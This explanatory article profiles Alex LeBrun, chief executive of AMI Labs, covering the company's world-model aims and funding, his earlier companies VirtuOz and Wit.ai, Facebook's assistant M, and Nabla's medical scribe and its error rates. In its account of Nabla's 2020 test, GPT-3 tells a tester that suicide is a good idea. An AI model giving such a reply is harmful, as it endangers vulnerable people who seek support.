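# Alex LeBrun as chief executive of AMI Labs, and the company's ties to Nabla

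## AMI Labs, Nabla and the announcement of a shared leader

Alex LeBrun (also written Alexandre Lebrun) is the chief executive of AMI Labs, an artificial intelligence company in Paris that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded in December 2025. LeBrun is also executive chairman of Nabla, which sells AI software to hospitals and medical practices. He co-founded Nabla and ran it until LeCun recruited him. The two companies have an exclusive partnership under which Nabla is to get AMI's technology before others.

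### The two companies

AMI is short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, and LeCun pronounces it like the French word for friend. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and medical scans still rely on. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He spent twelve years at Meta, Facebook's parent company, five as founding director of its research laboratory FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist. AMI has its headquarters in Paris and offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. The Decoder reported that in March 2026 it had only about a dozen employees across the four cities. AMI Labs says on its website that it wants to apply its research to industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care.

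Nabla is older than AMI and already has paying customers. LeBrun founded it with Delphine Groll and Martin Raison, and it has worked on machine learning for clinics since 2018. Its main product is an ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note that the doctor would otherwise have to type. It requires no dictation and connects to electronic health records. In December 2025 Nabla (2025) had, by its own count, more than 150 health systems and medical groups among its users, and it had raised $120 million from investors, including LeCun. In July 2026, when it appointed a new chief executive, Nabla (2026) reported reaching more than 190 organisations, 100,000 clinicians and 40 million patient encounters a year. AMI, with no product to sell, raised more than eight times as much in its first round as Nabla had raised in total by then.

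### Language models and world models

Most AI scribes run on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. At each step it scores every entry in its vocabulary, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again. This works because the list of possible next words is long but finite.

An LLM's best-known fault is hallucination, which means producing a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the input. The model predicts likely words, with no step that compares the finished sentence with what happened. Notes on chest pain usually record that the doctor listened to the patient's heart, so an LLM may write this even when the doctor didn't. In its December 2025 press release, Nabla listed three limits of LLMs in medicine: they hallucinate, their reasoning is non-deterministic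 (the same input can lead to different outputs), and they cope poorly with continuous data of several kinds at once. Few people in the industry would dispute the list, but Nabla had a reason to make it, because the same release announced a partnership to obtain a remedy.

The proposed remedy is a world model, an AI system that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Such a system can plan by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead from the current state and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. AMI Labs describes its aim in these terms and adds that the planning should stay within safety guardrails. It intends its models to learn mainly from cameras and other sensors, and less from text.

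Predicting what comes next in the world is difficult because, unlike with words, there is no finite list of possibilities. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) summarised an interview at a Paris conference in July 2026 in which LeCun explained the problem. Suppose a system has to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, while the camera pans across a room. The earlier frames do not determine what will come into view. Many continuations are possible, and a system that has to commit to one picture produces a blurry average of them.

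LeCun's way around this is JEPA, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which he developed at Meta. A JEPA system turns the scene into an abstract summary, then predicts the summary of what comes next without trying to fill in the pixels. In his example, someone drops a bottle. Anyone can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not the path of each droplet, so a good summary includes the fall and omits the droplets.

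LeCun also makes an argument based on the quantity of data. All the text on the internet comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone. The comparison counts raw bytes, and LeCun grants that video is highly repetitive. It does not show how much a learner can extract from each byte.

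In a January 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, LeCun said that LLMs cannot really reason or plan because they have no model of the world, and that the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by making them larger is simply false. This is the contested part of his position, and Meta's leadership was betting on the opposite. He also acknowledged that LLMs are extremely useful for writing, research and programming, and said that the newest chatbots are no longer pure LLMs because they combine a language model with perception systems and problem-solving code. LeBrun took a milder position in Nabla's release, saying that world models would "complement" today's LLMs. An AI system for doctors could then use an LLM to handle language and a world model to work out what is likely to happen to the patient.

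### From LeCun's departure to the launch

The news came out over four months. On 11 November 2025 Fortune (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that LeCun had told colleagues he meant to leave Meta and start a company. He confirmed this on LinkedIn about a week later. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) dates the confirmation to 18 November, while *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025) puts it on the Wednesday, which was the 19th. LeCun was to stay at Meta until the end of the year, so the common statement that he "left in November" refers to the announcement.

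LeCun's own explanation for leaving was mostly about fit. He said at the July conference that Meta had focused on catching up with rivals on LLMs, and that the nearest uses of world models are in factories, engines and other complex systems, which are of little interest to a company that connects people. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* gave other reasons, which could also be true. It cited Bloomberg reports that he had struggled to get money for fundamental research, and described a loss of influence after Meta created a new "Superintelligence Lab" and appointed a chief AI officer. The parting was friendly enough for LeCun to name Meta as a partner of the new company, although Meta did not invest in it.

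LeCun had not yet named his venture when he spoke at the AI-Pulse conference in Paris on 4 December. He said that Silicon Valley was "hypnotised" by generative AI, and Sifted's *Yann LeCun taps European talent for new startup* (2025) reported that he hinted he would build the company out of Europe.

LeBrun's name became public on the morning of Thursday 18 December 2025, when the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that LeCun had chosen him as chief executive and was in early talks to raise money. Kachwala (2025), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun targets $3.5 billion valuation for new AI startup*, relayed the report for Reuters, which had not yet received a reply from LeCun. By the end of the day, LeCun had announced the choice on LinkedIn, according to Smith, and Nabla had issued its press release.

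The headline of that release was about Nabla's partnership with AMI. LeBrun's move appeared well below it, under a subheading about a "planned leadership evolution". Nabla said LeBrun would step down as chief executive to take the same post at AMI, and would stay on as Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. Groll, the chief operating officer, would run Nabla day to day while the board looked for a successor. Nabla said its board supported the change, but gave no date on which LeBrun would start at AMI. The first reports also did not make clear what the partnership would involve. heise online's *Nick Clegg and Yann LeCun*, a German report from the same month, noted that LeCun had confirmed the partnership but that its exact form was unclear.

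Many accounts nevertheless date the appointment to January 2026, probably because AMI first presented itself to the public then. It put up its website, and on 22 January MIT Technology Review published an interview in which LeCun said that he would be executive chairman and LeBrun chief executive. Both companies' leaders had already made the choice public in December, five weeks earlier.

LeBrun's role made news again on 10 March 2026, when AMI officially launched and announced its funding. He posted that he was joining LeCun and the founding team, and TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-famous ex-employee Yann LeCun gets Alex LeBrun as CEO* reported that the start-up had appointed a new chief executive. However, LeBrun is the only chief executive AMI has had, and investors in the March round had known for almost three months that he would run the company.

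### The money

According to AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion, or about €890 million. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, the investment office of Jeff Bezos, co-led the round. The chipmaker Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and Singapore's state investor Temasek also took part. It was a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, which usually raises a few million dollars. Oreskovic (2026) called it the largest Europe had seen. Worldwide, it was second to the $2 billion that the American company Thinking Machines Lab raised in June 2025.

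The round valued AMI at $3.5 billion "pre-money". This is the value that a company and its investors agree on before the new cash goes in, or, as Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put it, "not including dollars raised". Adding the cash gives the post-money valuation:

$3.5 billion + $1.03 billion = $4.53 billion

If the March 2026 investors spent all the money on new shares at that price, they own just under 23 per cent of the company (1.03/4.53).

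In December the Financial Times had reported a smaller target of €500 million at a valuation of about €3 billion, or $586 million and $3.5 billion at the exchange rate Kachwala gave. LeCun got the valuation he had reportedly been seeking and about three quarters more money. A sale of €500 million would have given investors between 14 and 17 per cent of AMI, depending on whether the €3 billion included the new cash, and the founders ended up giving up a considerably larger share. Even so, outsiders had valued in the billions a company that was less than three months old and, when the talks began, had no revenue. Smith and Kachwala both noted in December that such a valuation could feed fears of an AI bubble.

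In its release of 21 July 2026, Nabla, whose executive chairman is AMI's chief executive, wrote that AMI had "recently raised more than $1.2 billion". That is at least $170 million more than the $1.03 billion figure, a difference too large to be explained by rounding.

Shorooq and Bitkraft, two investment firms that AMI did not name in its launch announcement, have since presented themselves as backers. Shorooq did so in SceneNow's *Shorooq Backs $1B Startup AMI Labs* (2026), and Bitkraft has a page on AMI Labs among its investments. They may have invested after March, but they may also have belonged to the original round, since AMI's list mentioned "other investors". SceneNow still gave the total as $1.03 billion in late April, AMI's updates page showed no further round in June, and The Next Web was still writing of $1 billion on 9 July.

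The other possible explanation is a currency mix-up. The European press reports the same round as €890 million, and EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, lists it on its site as S$1.31 billion. Someone who mistook the 1.03 billion for euros and converted it into dollars would get about $1.2 billion, which matches Nabla's figure well. This is only a guess, and neither company has published anything that would confirm it. The discrepancy remains unexplained, and AMI itself announced $1.03 billion.

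## LeBrun's career from VirtuOz to Facebook

LeBrun, whom LeCun chose to run AMI, had spent his career on software that handles language. He studied at two of France's elite engineering schools, taking a first degree in computer science at École Polytechnique and a master's in software engineering and cognitive sciences at Télécom Paris, according to The Org's career profile *Alexandre Lebrun*. His father had been one of Hewlett-Packard's first employees in Europe, and LeBrun said in an interview for Pear Healthcare Playbook's *Lessons from Alexandre Lebrun, CEO and Co-Founder of Nabla* that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur since he was six. Just after engineering school, he came across some simple chatbots online and decided to build his own for businesses.

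### VirtuOz

LeBrun and a team of engineers and linguists founded VirtuOz in Paris in 2002. It sold "virtual agents", chat programs that companies put on their websites to answer customers' questions. LeBrun told VentureBeat that his competitors' products only looked for keywords and returned canned replies, whereas VirtuOz's agents analysed the concepts in a question and improved with use. Analysing concepts helps when customers word the same problem differently. "I never got the book" and "Where is my order?" have no word in common, but a program that links both to late delivery can give both the same answer.

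A VentureBeat reporter tried an agent named Nina on the textbook-rental site Chegg. It answered almost every question but would not have passed for a person. LeBrun was later more critical of the product, calling it "very broken, but still helpful".

When a virtual agent could not answer, it passed the customer to a person, along with the conversation so far. VirtuOz described this arrangement at Discountéo, a French retailer, in a press release titled *VirtuOz intelligent virtual agents deliver 100 percent customer resolution*. The 100 per cent includes everything that the call centre's staff resolved, so it does not measure how much the software could do alone. LeBrun later used the same arrangement at Facebook, with far more people supporting the software.

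Companies paid for the agents to save on support staff. In *VirtuOz raises $11.4M from MDV in Series B funding*, the company's own announcement, LeBrun said some customers had cut their email by as much as half. Buyers included eBay, PayPal, AT&T, the French phone company SFR, the tax preparer H&R Block and L'Oréal. Selling to large companies with demanding purchasing departments is useful experience for a chief executive, but these buyers all wanted help answering the public, while AMI would be selling factories a system to control machinery.

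By the time of that $11.4 million round, VirtuOz had built more than 25 agents in seven languages and was profitable in Europe. LeBrun had moved the headquarters from Paris to California and wanted the money to expand in the United States. Mohr Davidow Ventures, a Californian firm, led the round, which brought the total raised to $13.4 million. The existing investors later added $7 million.

LeBrun was no longer chief executive when VirtuOz raised the last $7 million. The company's announcement, *VirtuOz raises $7 million in funding to fuel growth*, quotes Steve L. Adams as chief executive and a board member who said VirtuOz had hired a new executive team over the past year. Most biographies omit this and describe LeBrun as the founder and chief executive who sold the company. It is unclear whether he stepped aside or the board replaced him. Either way, Nabla was not the first company he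 founded that someone else later ran.

The buyer was Nuance Communications, the American speech-recognition company whose technology powered Apple's Siri. Aleph, French Tech Journal's *Alexandre LeBrun* and Pear Healthcare Playbook all date the sale to 2012, but reports from the time point to January 2013. TechCrunch obtained a Nuance memo about the purchase and published the news on 10 January, and Victor (2013) reproduced its report in *Nuance Buys Virtual Assistant Company VirtuOz*. Two months later Nuance announced a new product containing VirtuOz's technology, and Speech Technology's *Nuance Expands Nina to the Web and Beyond* noted that Nuance had "quietly acquired" the company in January. The two sides were presumably negotiating at the end of 2012, which may explain the earlier date.

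Nuance already had a voice assistant for phone apps called Nina, coincidentally also the name of Chegg's agent, but it lacked typed conversation on websites, which VirtuOz supplied. About three quarters of VirtuOz's customers were already Nuance's, according to Opus Research's *Nuance Quick to Launch a Multi-Channel PVA Combining Nina and VirtuOZ* (2013). Nuance put VirtuOz into its enterprise division, which had about 3,000 corporate customers, and renamed the product Nina Web. It was still on sale a year later, when Seybold (2014), in *Nina Web from Nuance*, judged it stronger than before. LeBrun stayed at Nuance only briefly, as vice president of special projects.

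### Wit.ai

About two years after Siri's release, LeBrun noticed more and more developers trying to build apps that people could talk to. Most were not language specialists, and hiring specialists was expensive. In mid-2013 he founded Wit.ai in Silicon Valley with two other French engineers, Willy Blandin and Laurent Landowski. VirtuOz had built finished agents for big companies, while Wit.ai offered the language-handling part to any programmer. LeBrun compared the idea to Twilio and Stripe, which let programmers add phone calls or card payments to an app with a few lines of code. Ohanian (2014) announced the company in *Wit.ai (YC W14) is Twilio for natural language* for Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had taken it into its winter 2014 group.

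Suppose a developer is making an alarm-clock app. The developer gives Wit.ai some sentences that a user might say, such as "wake me at seven tomorrow" and "set an alarm for half past six", and labels each one with the intent, or what the user wants, which here is `set_alarm`. The developer also marks the entities, the words that carry the details. In the first sentence, the entity is the time, "seven tomorrow". Wit.ai then trains a statistical model on the examples.

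Once the app is in use, it sends each spoken request to Wit.ai, which turns the speech into text, picks the likeliest intent and finds the entities. "Seven tomorrow" is of little use to a clock, so the service also works out the actual date and time. If the user spoke on 18 March 2014, the answer that comes back would look like this in simplified form:

`{"intent": "set_alarm", "datetime": "2014-03-19T07:00"}`

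The app's own code then sets the alarm. The model can often recognise a new sentence, such as "get me up at seven", from its similarity to the examples, so the developer does not have to foresee every wording.

Smith (2015), an academic who wrote about Facebook's later use of Wit.ai's technology, understood it to rest on conditional random fields, a statistical method that labels each word in a sentence using the words around it. The method suits the task well because "seven" is a time in "wake me at seven" and a number of people in "a table for seven". Smith did not consider the technology to be at the cutting edge of AI. It could also handle only the kinds of request for which somebody had defined an intent. An alarm-clock app needs a handful of intents, but an assistant that accepts any request would need an unlimited number.

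LeBrun kept Wit.ai open and free to join because he wanted as many queries as possible to pass through it, according to Opus Research's *Facebook Buys an Open Platform for Voice-Based Intelligent Assistance* (2015). He knew from experience that understanding improves with volume. By January 2015, more than 6,000 developers had signed up, and the service was running in hundreds of apps and devices. Opus Research suspected that a small minority of those developers accounted for most of the activity, as is usual with free accounts.

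Wit.ai had raised $3 million in October 2014 from Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Alven Capital (Constine, 2015, *Facebook acquiert Wit.ai, startup financée par Andreessen Horowitz, NEA, Alven Capital*). On 5 January 2015, when it was a year and a half old, it announced that it was joining Facebook. The price was undisclosed (The Next Web, 2015, *Facebook acquires speech recognition startup Wit.ai*), so the investors' return is unknown. Wit.ai promised that the platform would stay open and "become entirely free", which suggests that some users had been paying. Still, the company was sold before it had to show that it could support itself on developers' payments.

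VirtuOz and Wit.ai together raised about $23 million in these rounds, and AMI's first round was about 44 times that total.

Opus Research saw Facebook's purchase partly as an "acqui-hire", a deal in which the buyer mainly wants the people. LeBrun has said he chose Facebook for its researchers. In 2016 he was still running the platform inside Facebook, and more than 45,000 developers were using it, according to Speech Technology's *The 2016 Speech Industry Luminaries* (2016).

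### The assistant M

Snyder (2015), in *Is Facebook channeling the power of Siri?*, expected the deal to let people post status updates by talking. LeBrun instead planned an assistant that would combine people and software. In March 2015 he met Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and asked to hire a few hundred "concierges" for it. Zuckerberg agreed after 25 minutes. LeBrun tells the story in *From Zuck’s office to personalized healthcare*, a retrospective on Nabla's website. In 2002 he had been sure that bots would replace most customer-service staff within five years, but by 2015 he thought that AI could not do some sophisticated tasks alone and should help people with them instead.

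Facebook launched the assistant, M, in its Messenger app in August 2015, at first for a few hundred users around San Francisco. Users could type a request for M to buy a present, book a restaurant or arrange a trip. M was built on Wit.ai's technology, but human operators, whom Facebook called trainers, checked what the software proposed and did the tasks it could not. Bustle's *The New Facebook Messenger Personal Assistant* relayed two examples from Wired. If someone asked for a joke, the software fetched one from an online service and a trainer approved it if it was funny. If someone wanted an appointment for a driving test, a trainer called the licensing office.

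The trainers were also there to teach the software. "Everything the trainers do, we record every step," LeBrun told Wired, as quoted in Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs*. A learning algorithm could then look for patterns in those records and try to reproduce the trainers' decisions. The software was supposed to take on more of the work over time, although LeBrun expected to need human trainers for years.

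Speech Technology called LeBrun instrumental in M's development and reported that he led a team of dozens of contractors working as trainers. He had asked for a few hundred, and Facebook later declined to say how many there were.

M had improved somewhat by November 2015, when Facebook's post *Teaching machines to see and understand* described the addition of "memory networks", a design from LeCun's laboratory FAIR that gives a neural network a kind of short-term memory. When someone wanted to send flowers, M could now begin by asking about the budget and the destination. According to the post, M would need language, vision, prediction and planning before it could handle most requests without people. FAIR's work on prediction and planning was at an early stage. Its system for predicting whether precarious stacks of blocks would fall was right 90 per cent of the time, which Facebook said was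 better than most people. LeCun now wants prediction and planning from world models too, so the connection between his research and LeBrun's products is about ten years older than AMI. In a passage quoted in *OK Facebook* (2017), LeCun said the assistant of the future was "basically M, but completely automated and personalized".

The automation never got far enough. By April 2017 Landowski, LeBrun's co-founder at Wit.ai, was leading M, and he told MIT Technology Review that the goal might be "10 years or more" away. Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot*, which discusses that article, explains that Facebook could not keep relying on people in the meantime because Messenger had 1.2 billion users. As a rough calculation, if each user made one request a week that took a trainer five minutes, the work would come to 100 million hours a week, or 2.5 million full-time jobs. Even if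 only 1% of users did so, Facebook would need 25,000 trainers for a service inside a free app.

Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018. It had never opened the service widely, and Quartz's *Facebook is shuttering M, its personal assistant* reported about 2,000 users, all in California. Facebook said it had launched M to learn what people wanted from an assistant and had learned a lot, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. Some of M's automatic suggestions remained in Messenger.

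LeBrun calls M a "semi-failure" and blames its breadth. He writes that it is hard to be good at so many things at once, and that the team had only a loose definition of success. The loose definition was a technical problem as well as a managerial one, because a learning system needs a measure of success to improve against, and a birthday present is much harder to score than an alarm set for seven. His explanation also fits the problem of cost, since the software saw too few requests of each kind to learn from and the expensive people had to stay. Even so, Thiga's *My journey building 3 AI-first companies* (2024) summarises a 2024 talk in which he still held up M as an example of how powerful it can be to combine people and software.

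### FAIR and Yann LeCun

LeBrun's other job at Facebook was head of engineering at FAIR, where he reported directly to LeCun. It is unclear when he started. The Org lists him at the laboratory for his whole time at Facebook, from January 2015 to September 2018, but the 2016 profile in Speech Technology covers only Wit.ai and M, and he describes three years of research on M. He may have done both jobs at once, or moved fully to FAIR when Landowski took charge of M. The two men's working relationship goes back to Facebook's purchase of Wit.ai, and LeCun had seen LeBrun at work for several years before needing a chief executive.

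FAIR was small but growing quickly when LeBrun arrived at Facebook. Popular Science's *Facebook’s New Personal Assistant, M, Is a Mix Of Man And Machine* reported that it had 45 people in August 2015, spread over Menlo Park, New York and Paris. LeBrun remembers the AI teams' desks being right around Zuckerberg's, a sign of the company's priorities. He told Pear Healthcare Playbook that Facebook ran FAIR like a university department and judged it by publications and citations, while a separate group, Applied Machine Learning, handled the AI in Facebook's products. He described FAIR as completely unrelated to the product side, which somewhat overstates the separation, since FAIR's memory networks were used in M.

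AI research depends on large experiments that take a great deal of programming and computing. FAIR's engineers did that work for the scientists, and LeBrun's job was to help the scientists succeed. One of his projects was Tamagobot, a chatbot that learned from a huge amount of data instead of following a tree of hand-written rules. He considers it an early version of an LLM.

LeBrun's work at FAIR is the part of his early career that most resembles AMI, a research company where scientists will also need a lot of engineering and computing. It is good evidence that he can organise engineers around researchers, and that LeCun liked how he did it. But LeCun directed the research, and Facebook paid for it. LeBrun had what he called "unlimited resources", and no investors were waiting for the laboratory to produce something they could sell. His work there did not test whether he could turn research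 into a business, which is his job at AMI.

He left in 2018 because he wanted to make products again. He felt that FAIR had done incredible things without a real-world application. He thought of building a new M for a single field, and considered transport and health care. Health care looked more promising, but it frightened him because so many start-ups had failed to find a way to sell to it. He and his colleagues had talked to hundreds of doctors and nurses and were still hesitating when LeCun visited their office. LeCun told them that AI would do more good in health care than in any other industry, and that they were the right team to try. They went ahead with the company that became Nabla.

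## Nabla's product and record under LeBrun

LeBrun, Delphine Groll and Martin Raison started Nabla in 2018 without a settled product. Groll had run business development and communications for two French media groups, Aufeminin and My Little Paris. Laurent Landowski, LeBrun's co-founder at Wit.ai, became chief product officer. They knew a lot about software but, as LeBrun later admitted, not much about health care. They went through two other business plans over about five years before arriving at the ambient scribe.

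### The 2020 test of GPT-3

Nabla drew attention with an experiment before it had patients or customers. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an LLM with 175 billion parameters, in the summer of 2020, and some people were predicting that algorithms would soon outperform doctors. A machine-learning engineer, a cardiovascular doctor and a product manager at Nabla tested the model on six medical tasks, starting with those where a mistake would do the least harm. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, presented the results, and the AI Incident Database dates its publication to 27 October 2020. OpenAI classed health care as high-stakes in its guidelines and did not support using GPT-3 for diagnosis.

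In the easiest task, booking an appointment, GPT-3 could hold the conversation, but after a few messages it offered 7pm to a patient who had set a 6pm constraint at the start. For an insurance check, the testers gave it a four-page table of benefits that listed the patient's share of the bill as $10 for an X-ray and $20 for an MRI. It found the price of the X-ray but could not add up the cost of several examinations.

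When tested for mental health support, it told the testers in one exchange that suicide was a good idea. In another, it suggested recycling more to relieve stress, with reasoning they found convoluted but sensible. They compared it with Eliza, a 1966 chatbot that followed hand-written rules. Eliza was far cruder, but its makers controlled every reply and could be certain that none was harmful.

The fourth job, medical documentation, is closest to what Nabla sells today. When GPT-3 summarised or simplified medical text, it oversimplified dangerously and had trouble connecting causes with consequences. Its answers to doctors' factual questions, for example about drug doses, were grammatical but often wrong, and came without references a doctor could check. Riera and colleagues worried that a tired doctor in an emergency department would mistake a well-formed sentence for a medically sound one.

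GPT-3 did worst at diagnosis. Given the symptoms of a little girl with a fever, it ignored the fever, which pointed to ethmoiditis (an infection of the sinuses near the eyes), and mentioned a rash she did not have. In another case, it missed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and recommended stretches.

The write-up gives one or two examples for most of the jobs and no counts, so it shows that GPT-3 could make these mistakes but not how often it did. Riera and colleagues also found that small changes in the wording of a question could alter the answer, and that answers depended heavily on the "temperature", a setting that controls how readily the model picks less likely words. The same question produced two opposite answers at a temperature of 0.9 and the same answer every time at zero, though a repeatable answer can still be wrong.

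They concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready to help doctors in real time, and that several models, each trained for one task, still worked better than a single ambitious one. They thought GPT-3 was nearly ready for only one use, friendly small talk with exhausted doctors. But they expected language models to improve quickly, and listed automatic summaries of consultations among the uses that would benefit.

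LeCun read drafts of the write-up. He also said publicly that GPT-3 was "not very good" as a dialogue system, according to *Facebook's chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is 'not very good'*. He therefore already doubted LLMs and was involved with Nabla five years before AMI existed. The test is now of historical interest, since OpenAI and its rivals have long since surpassed GPT-3.

### From a women's clinic to a scribe

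LeBrun decided to learn about medicine by providing it. Nabla raised €17 million (about $20 million) and on 8 April 2021 opened a digital clinic for women in France and the UK, with its own doctors answering patients through an app. Hundreds of people signed up on the first day. LeBrun recalls being frustrated that evening because medical confidentiality prevented everyone outside the clinical team, including him, from finding out what the patients had wanted or whether they were satisfied. Nabla therefore couldn't improve its product by watching its users, as internet companies normally do.

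FemTech Insider reported that Nabla stopped selling to consumers about a year after the clinic's launch. Other clinics had begun asking for the software behind the app, so the company made it available to them in June 2022. Early customers included fertility and women's health clinics, the cancer-care company Resilience and a provider of virtual primary care in nine African countries. LeBrun said at the time that patients' use of many digital clinics was levelling off or falling.

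This second plan did not last long either. The platform was mainly for "asynchronous" care, in which patients and doctors exchange messages at different times. Jay Parkinson, a doctor who had built a similar service and became Nabla's chief medical officer, thought the market for it was small. Nabla was also developing a tool that took notes on spoken consultations. In *Nabla*, Parkinson recalls advising the company to abandon the platform and focus entirely on the note-taker.

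Nabla launched its product in March 2023 under the name Copilot. It was a Chrome extension that transcribed video consultations and drafted summaries, prescriptions and follow-up letters. Becker's Hospital Review reported that it ran on GPT-3 and that 20 clinics in the United States and France were using it.

Nabla had pronounced GPT-3 unfit for medical documentation less than two and a half years earlier. OpenAI had since improved its models, but Nabla had also chosen an easier task for them. Summarising a consultation mostly requires a model to rearrange what the doctor and patient have just said, whereas diagnosing a patient requires it to supply medical knowledge of its own. The doctor, who was at the consultation, can also correct the summary.

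Within months, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, planned to introduce the product in Northern California, where Kaiser had 10,000 doctors, according to a summary of TechCrunch's report. By January 2024 Nabla had more than 20,000 users and had decided to stop relying on OpenAI. Best of AI, summarising a Forbes article, attributed the decision to the limitations of GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Nabla's lack of control over them. Nabla would instead adapt open models, which anyone can download and train further, from the French start-up Mistral and from Facebook, where LeCun was still chief AI scientist.

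LeBrun dropped two products that had users, each about a year after launch, and the third succeeded. That is a good record for someone looking for a market. It is less clear how this habit would serve AMI, whose research may take years to produce anything a customer can try.

### How the scribe works and where errors can enter

A patient might tell her doctor that she stopped taking pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, last week and that her mother had breast cancer. Those remarks go through several stages before they reach her file, and a mistake at any stage passes to the next.

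The software first has to pick up the sound, and a mask, a noisy corridor or two people talking at once can make it miss a word. It also misses anything that isn't said aloud, such as a swelling that the doctor feels but doesn't mention.

A study from the US Veterans Health Administration tested AI scribes in difficult conditions. Eleven scribes from undisclosed vendors and three human clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them, according to NEJM Clinician. In the visit where doctor and patient wore masks, the clinicians' notes averaged 42.2 points out of 50 and the scribes' 34.8, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. In the two visits with accented speech, the difference was not statistically significant. The scribes also did worse in visits without masks, in one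 case averaging 20.3 to the clinicians' 43.8, so poor sound only partly explains their lower scores. It is not known whether Nabla's scribe was among the 11.

The next stage turns the sound into a transcript. Stern and Humeau, in *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters*, explain why Nabla built its own system for this. General speech recognition follows a conversation but mangles the names of drugs, while medical dictation software knows the drugs but loses the conversation. The two Nabla engineers measured the problem in early 2023 with an error rate for medical terms:

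error rate = 1 − (medical terms transcribed correctly ÷ medical terms spoken)

Nabla compared several commercial systems with Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI lets anyone download and adapt. Nabla then trained Whisper further on about 1,300 hours of French and English speech. The table gives the error rates for Microsoft's Azure, the best of the commercial systems overall, and for Whisper before and after the extra training. If a doctor names ten drugs and the software gets eight right, the error rate is 20 per cent.

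| System | English, everyday words | English, medical terms | French, everyday words | French, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 12.1 | 21.9 | 13.1 | 26.0 |
| Whisper, unmodified | 11.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 27.2 |
| Nabla's version of Whisper | 10.2 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 13.4 |

In French, Nabla halved Azure's errors on medical terms. In English, the language of most of its present customers, the improvement was just over two percentage points, and the system still got about one medical term in five wrong. The test may have overstated the accuracy of Nabla's version, because Nabla employees dictated the test sentences and had also recorded some of the training material. But the sentences were short and packed with difficult terms, which are less frequent in real conversations.

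Nabla combined the two systems in its product. Azure produced a live transcript, shown in grey, and Nabla's own model then corrected each finished segment and showed the result in white. If both misheard "pantoprazole", the transcript was already missing the name of the patient's medicine. When cardiologists tried the Dutch-language output of the scribe from Epic, which makes a widely used EHR, it wrote pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, or plant care. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* calls this a substitution that no human scribe would make.

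An LLM then writes the draft note from the transcript. It has to discard small talk and group related details, such as chest pain mentioned at the start and shortness of breath mentioned five minutes later. Medical Economics (2026) describes this selection as the main advance over older voice-to-text tools. It is also a new source of error, because the note can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. The LLM might list pantoprazole as a current medicine, leave it out, or attribute the mother's cancer to the patient. The Dutch cardiologists once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had only described their cancer treatment.

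The best available measurement of these errors comes from a study by Asgari and colleagues, which is not specific to Nabla. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of LLM-written notes from 18 experimental set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 1.47 per cent of the sentences contained hallucinations, and that 44 per cent of those were serious enough to affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Omissions were more common, at 3.45 per cent. By these figures, about one sentence in 155 contains a serious hallucination. If the errors were spread evenly, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one.

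The doctor is supposed to catch any earlier errors. In MPR News' *Doctors are drowning in paperwork. Some companies claim AI can help* (2023), a Nabla co-founder said that the doctor approves the report with one click and that "99% of the time it's right and it works". He offered no data for the figure, which is hard to reconcile with the error rates that Nabla and others have measured, unless "right" means good enough to sign. A high success rate also makes the check less reliable, since people who almost never find a mistake tend to stop looking. Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page points to them.

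Facebook could not launch its assistant M widely because the people behind it cost too much to employ. Doctors check the notes that Nabla's scribe drafts, which they would otherwise have to write in full, so Nabla can add users without hiring people to check the notes.

After the doctor approves the note, the software sends it to the EHR, the program that holds the patient's records. For example, the scribe that Nabla supplied to the software company NextGen in 2023 sent the reviewed note directly to NextGen's record system. A note can still end up in the wrong patient's file or the wrong field. The greater danger is that a mistake in the record looks like an established fact, and the next doctor may prescribe based on it.

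### Whisper's invented text

On 26 October 2024 the Associated Press published Burke and Schellmann's *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, which reported that Whisper sometimes writes whole sentences that nobody spoke. When one speaker mentioned a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and the killing of several people. In another transcript it invented a medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics". The fabrications tended to occur during pauses, background noise or music.

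Estimates of how often this happened varied widely. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. One developer found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. A group of computer scientists counted 187 cases in more than 13,000 short, clear recordings, or about 1.4 per cent. The length of the recordings probably explains part of the difference, since a long meeting offers more chances for error than a clip of a few seconds. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia judged nearly 40 per cent of the inventions they studied to be harmful or concerning.

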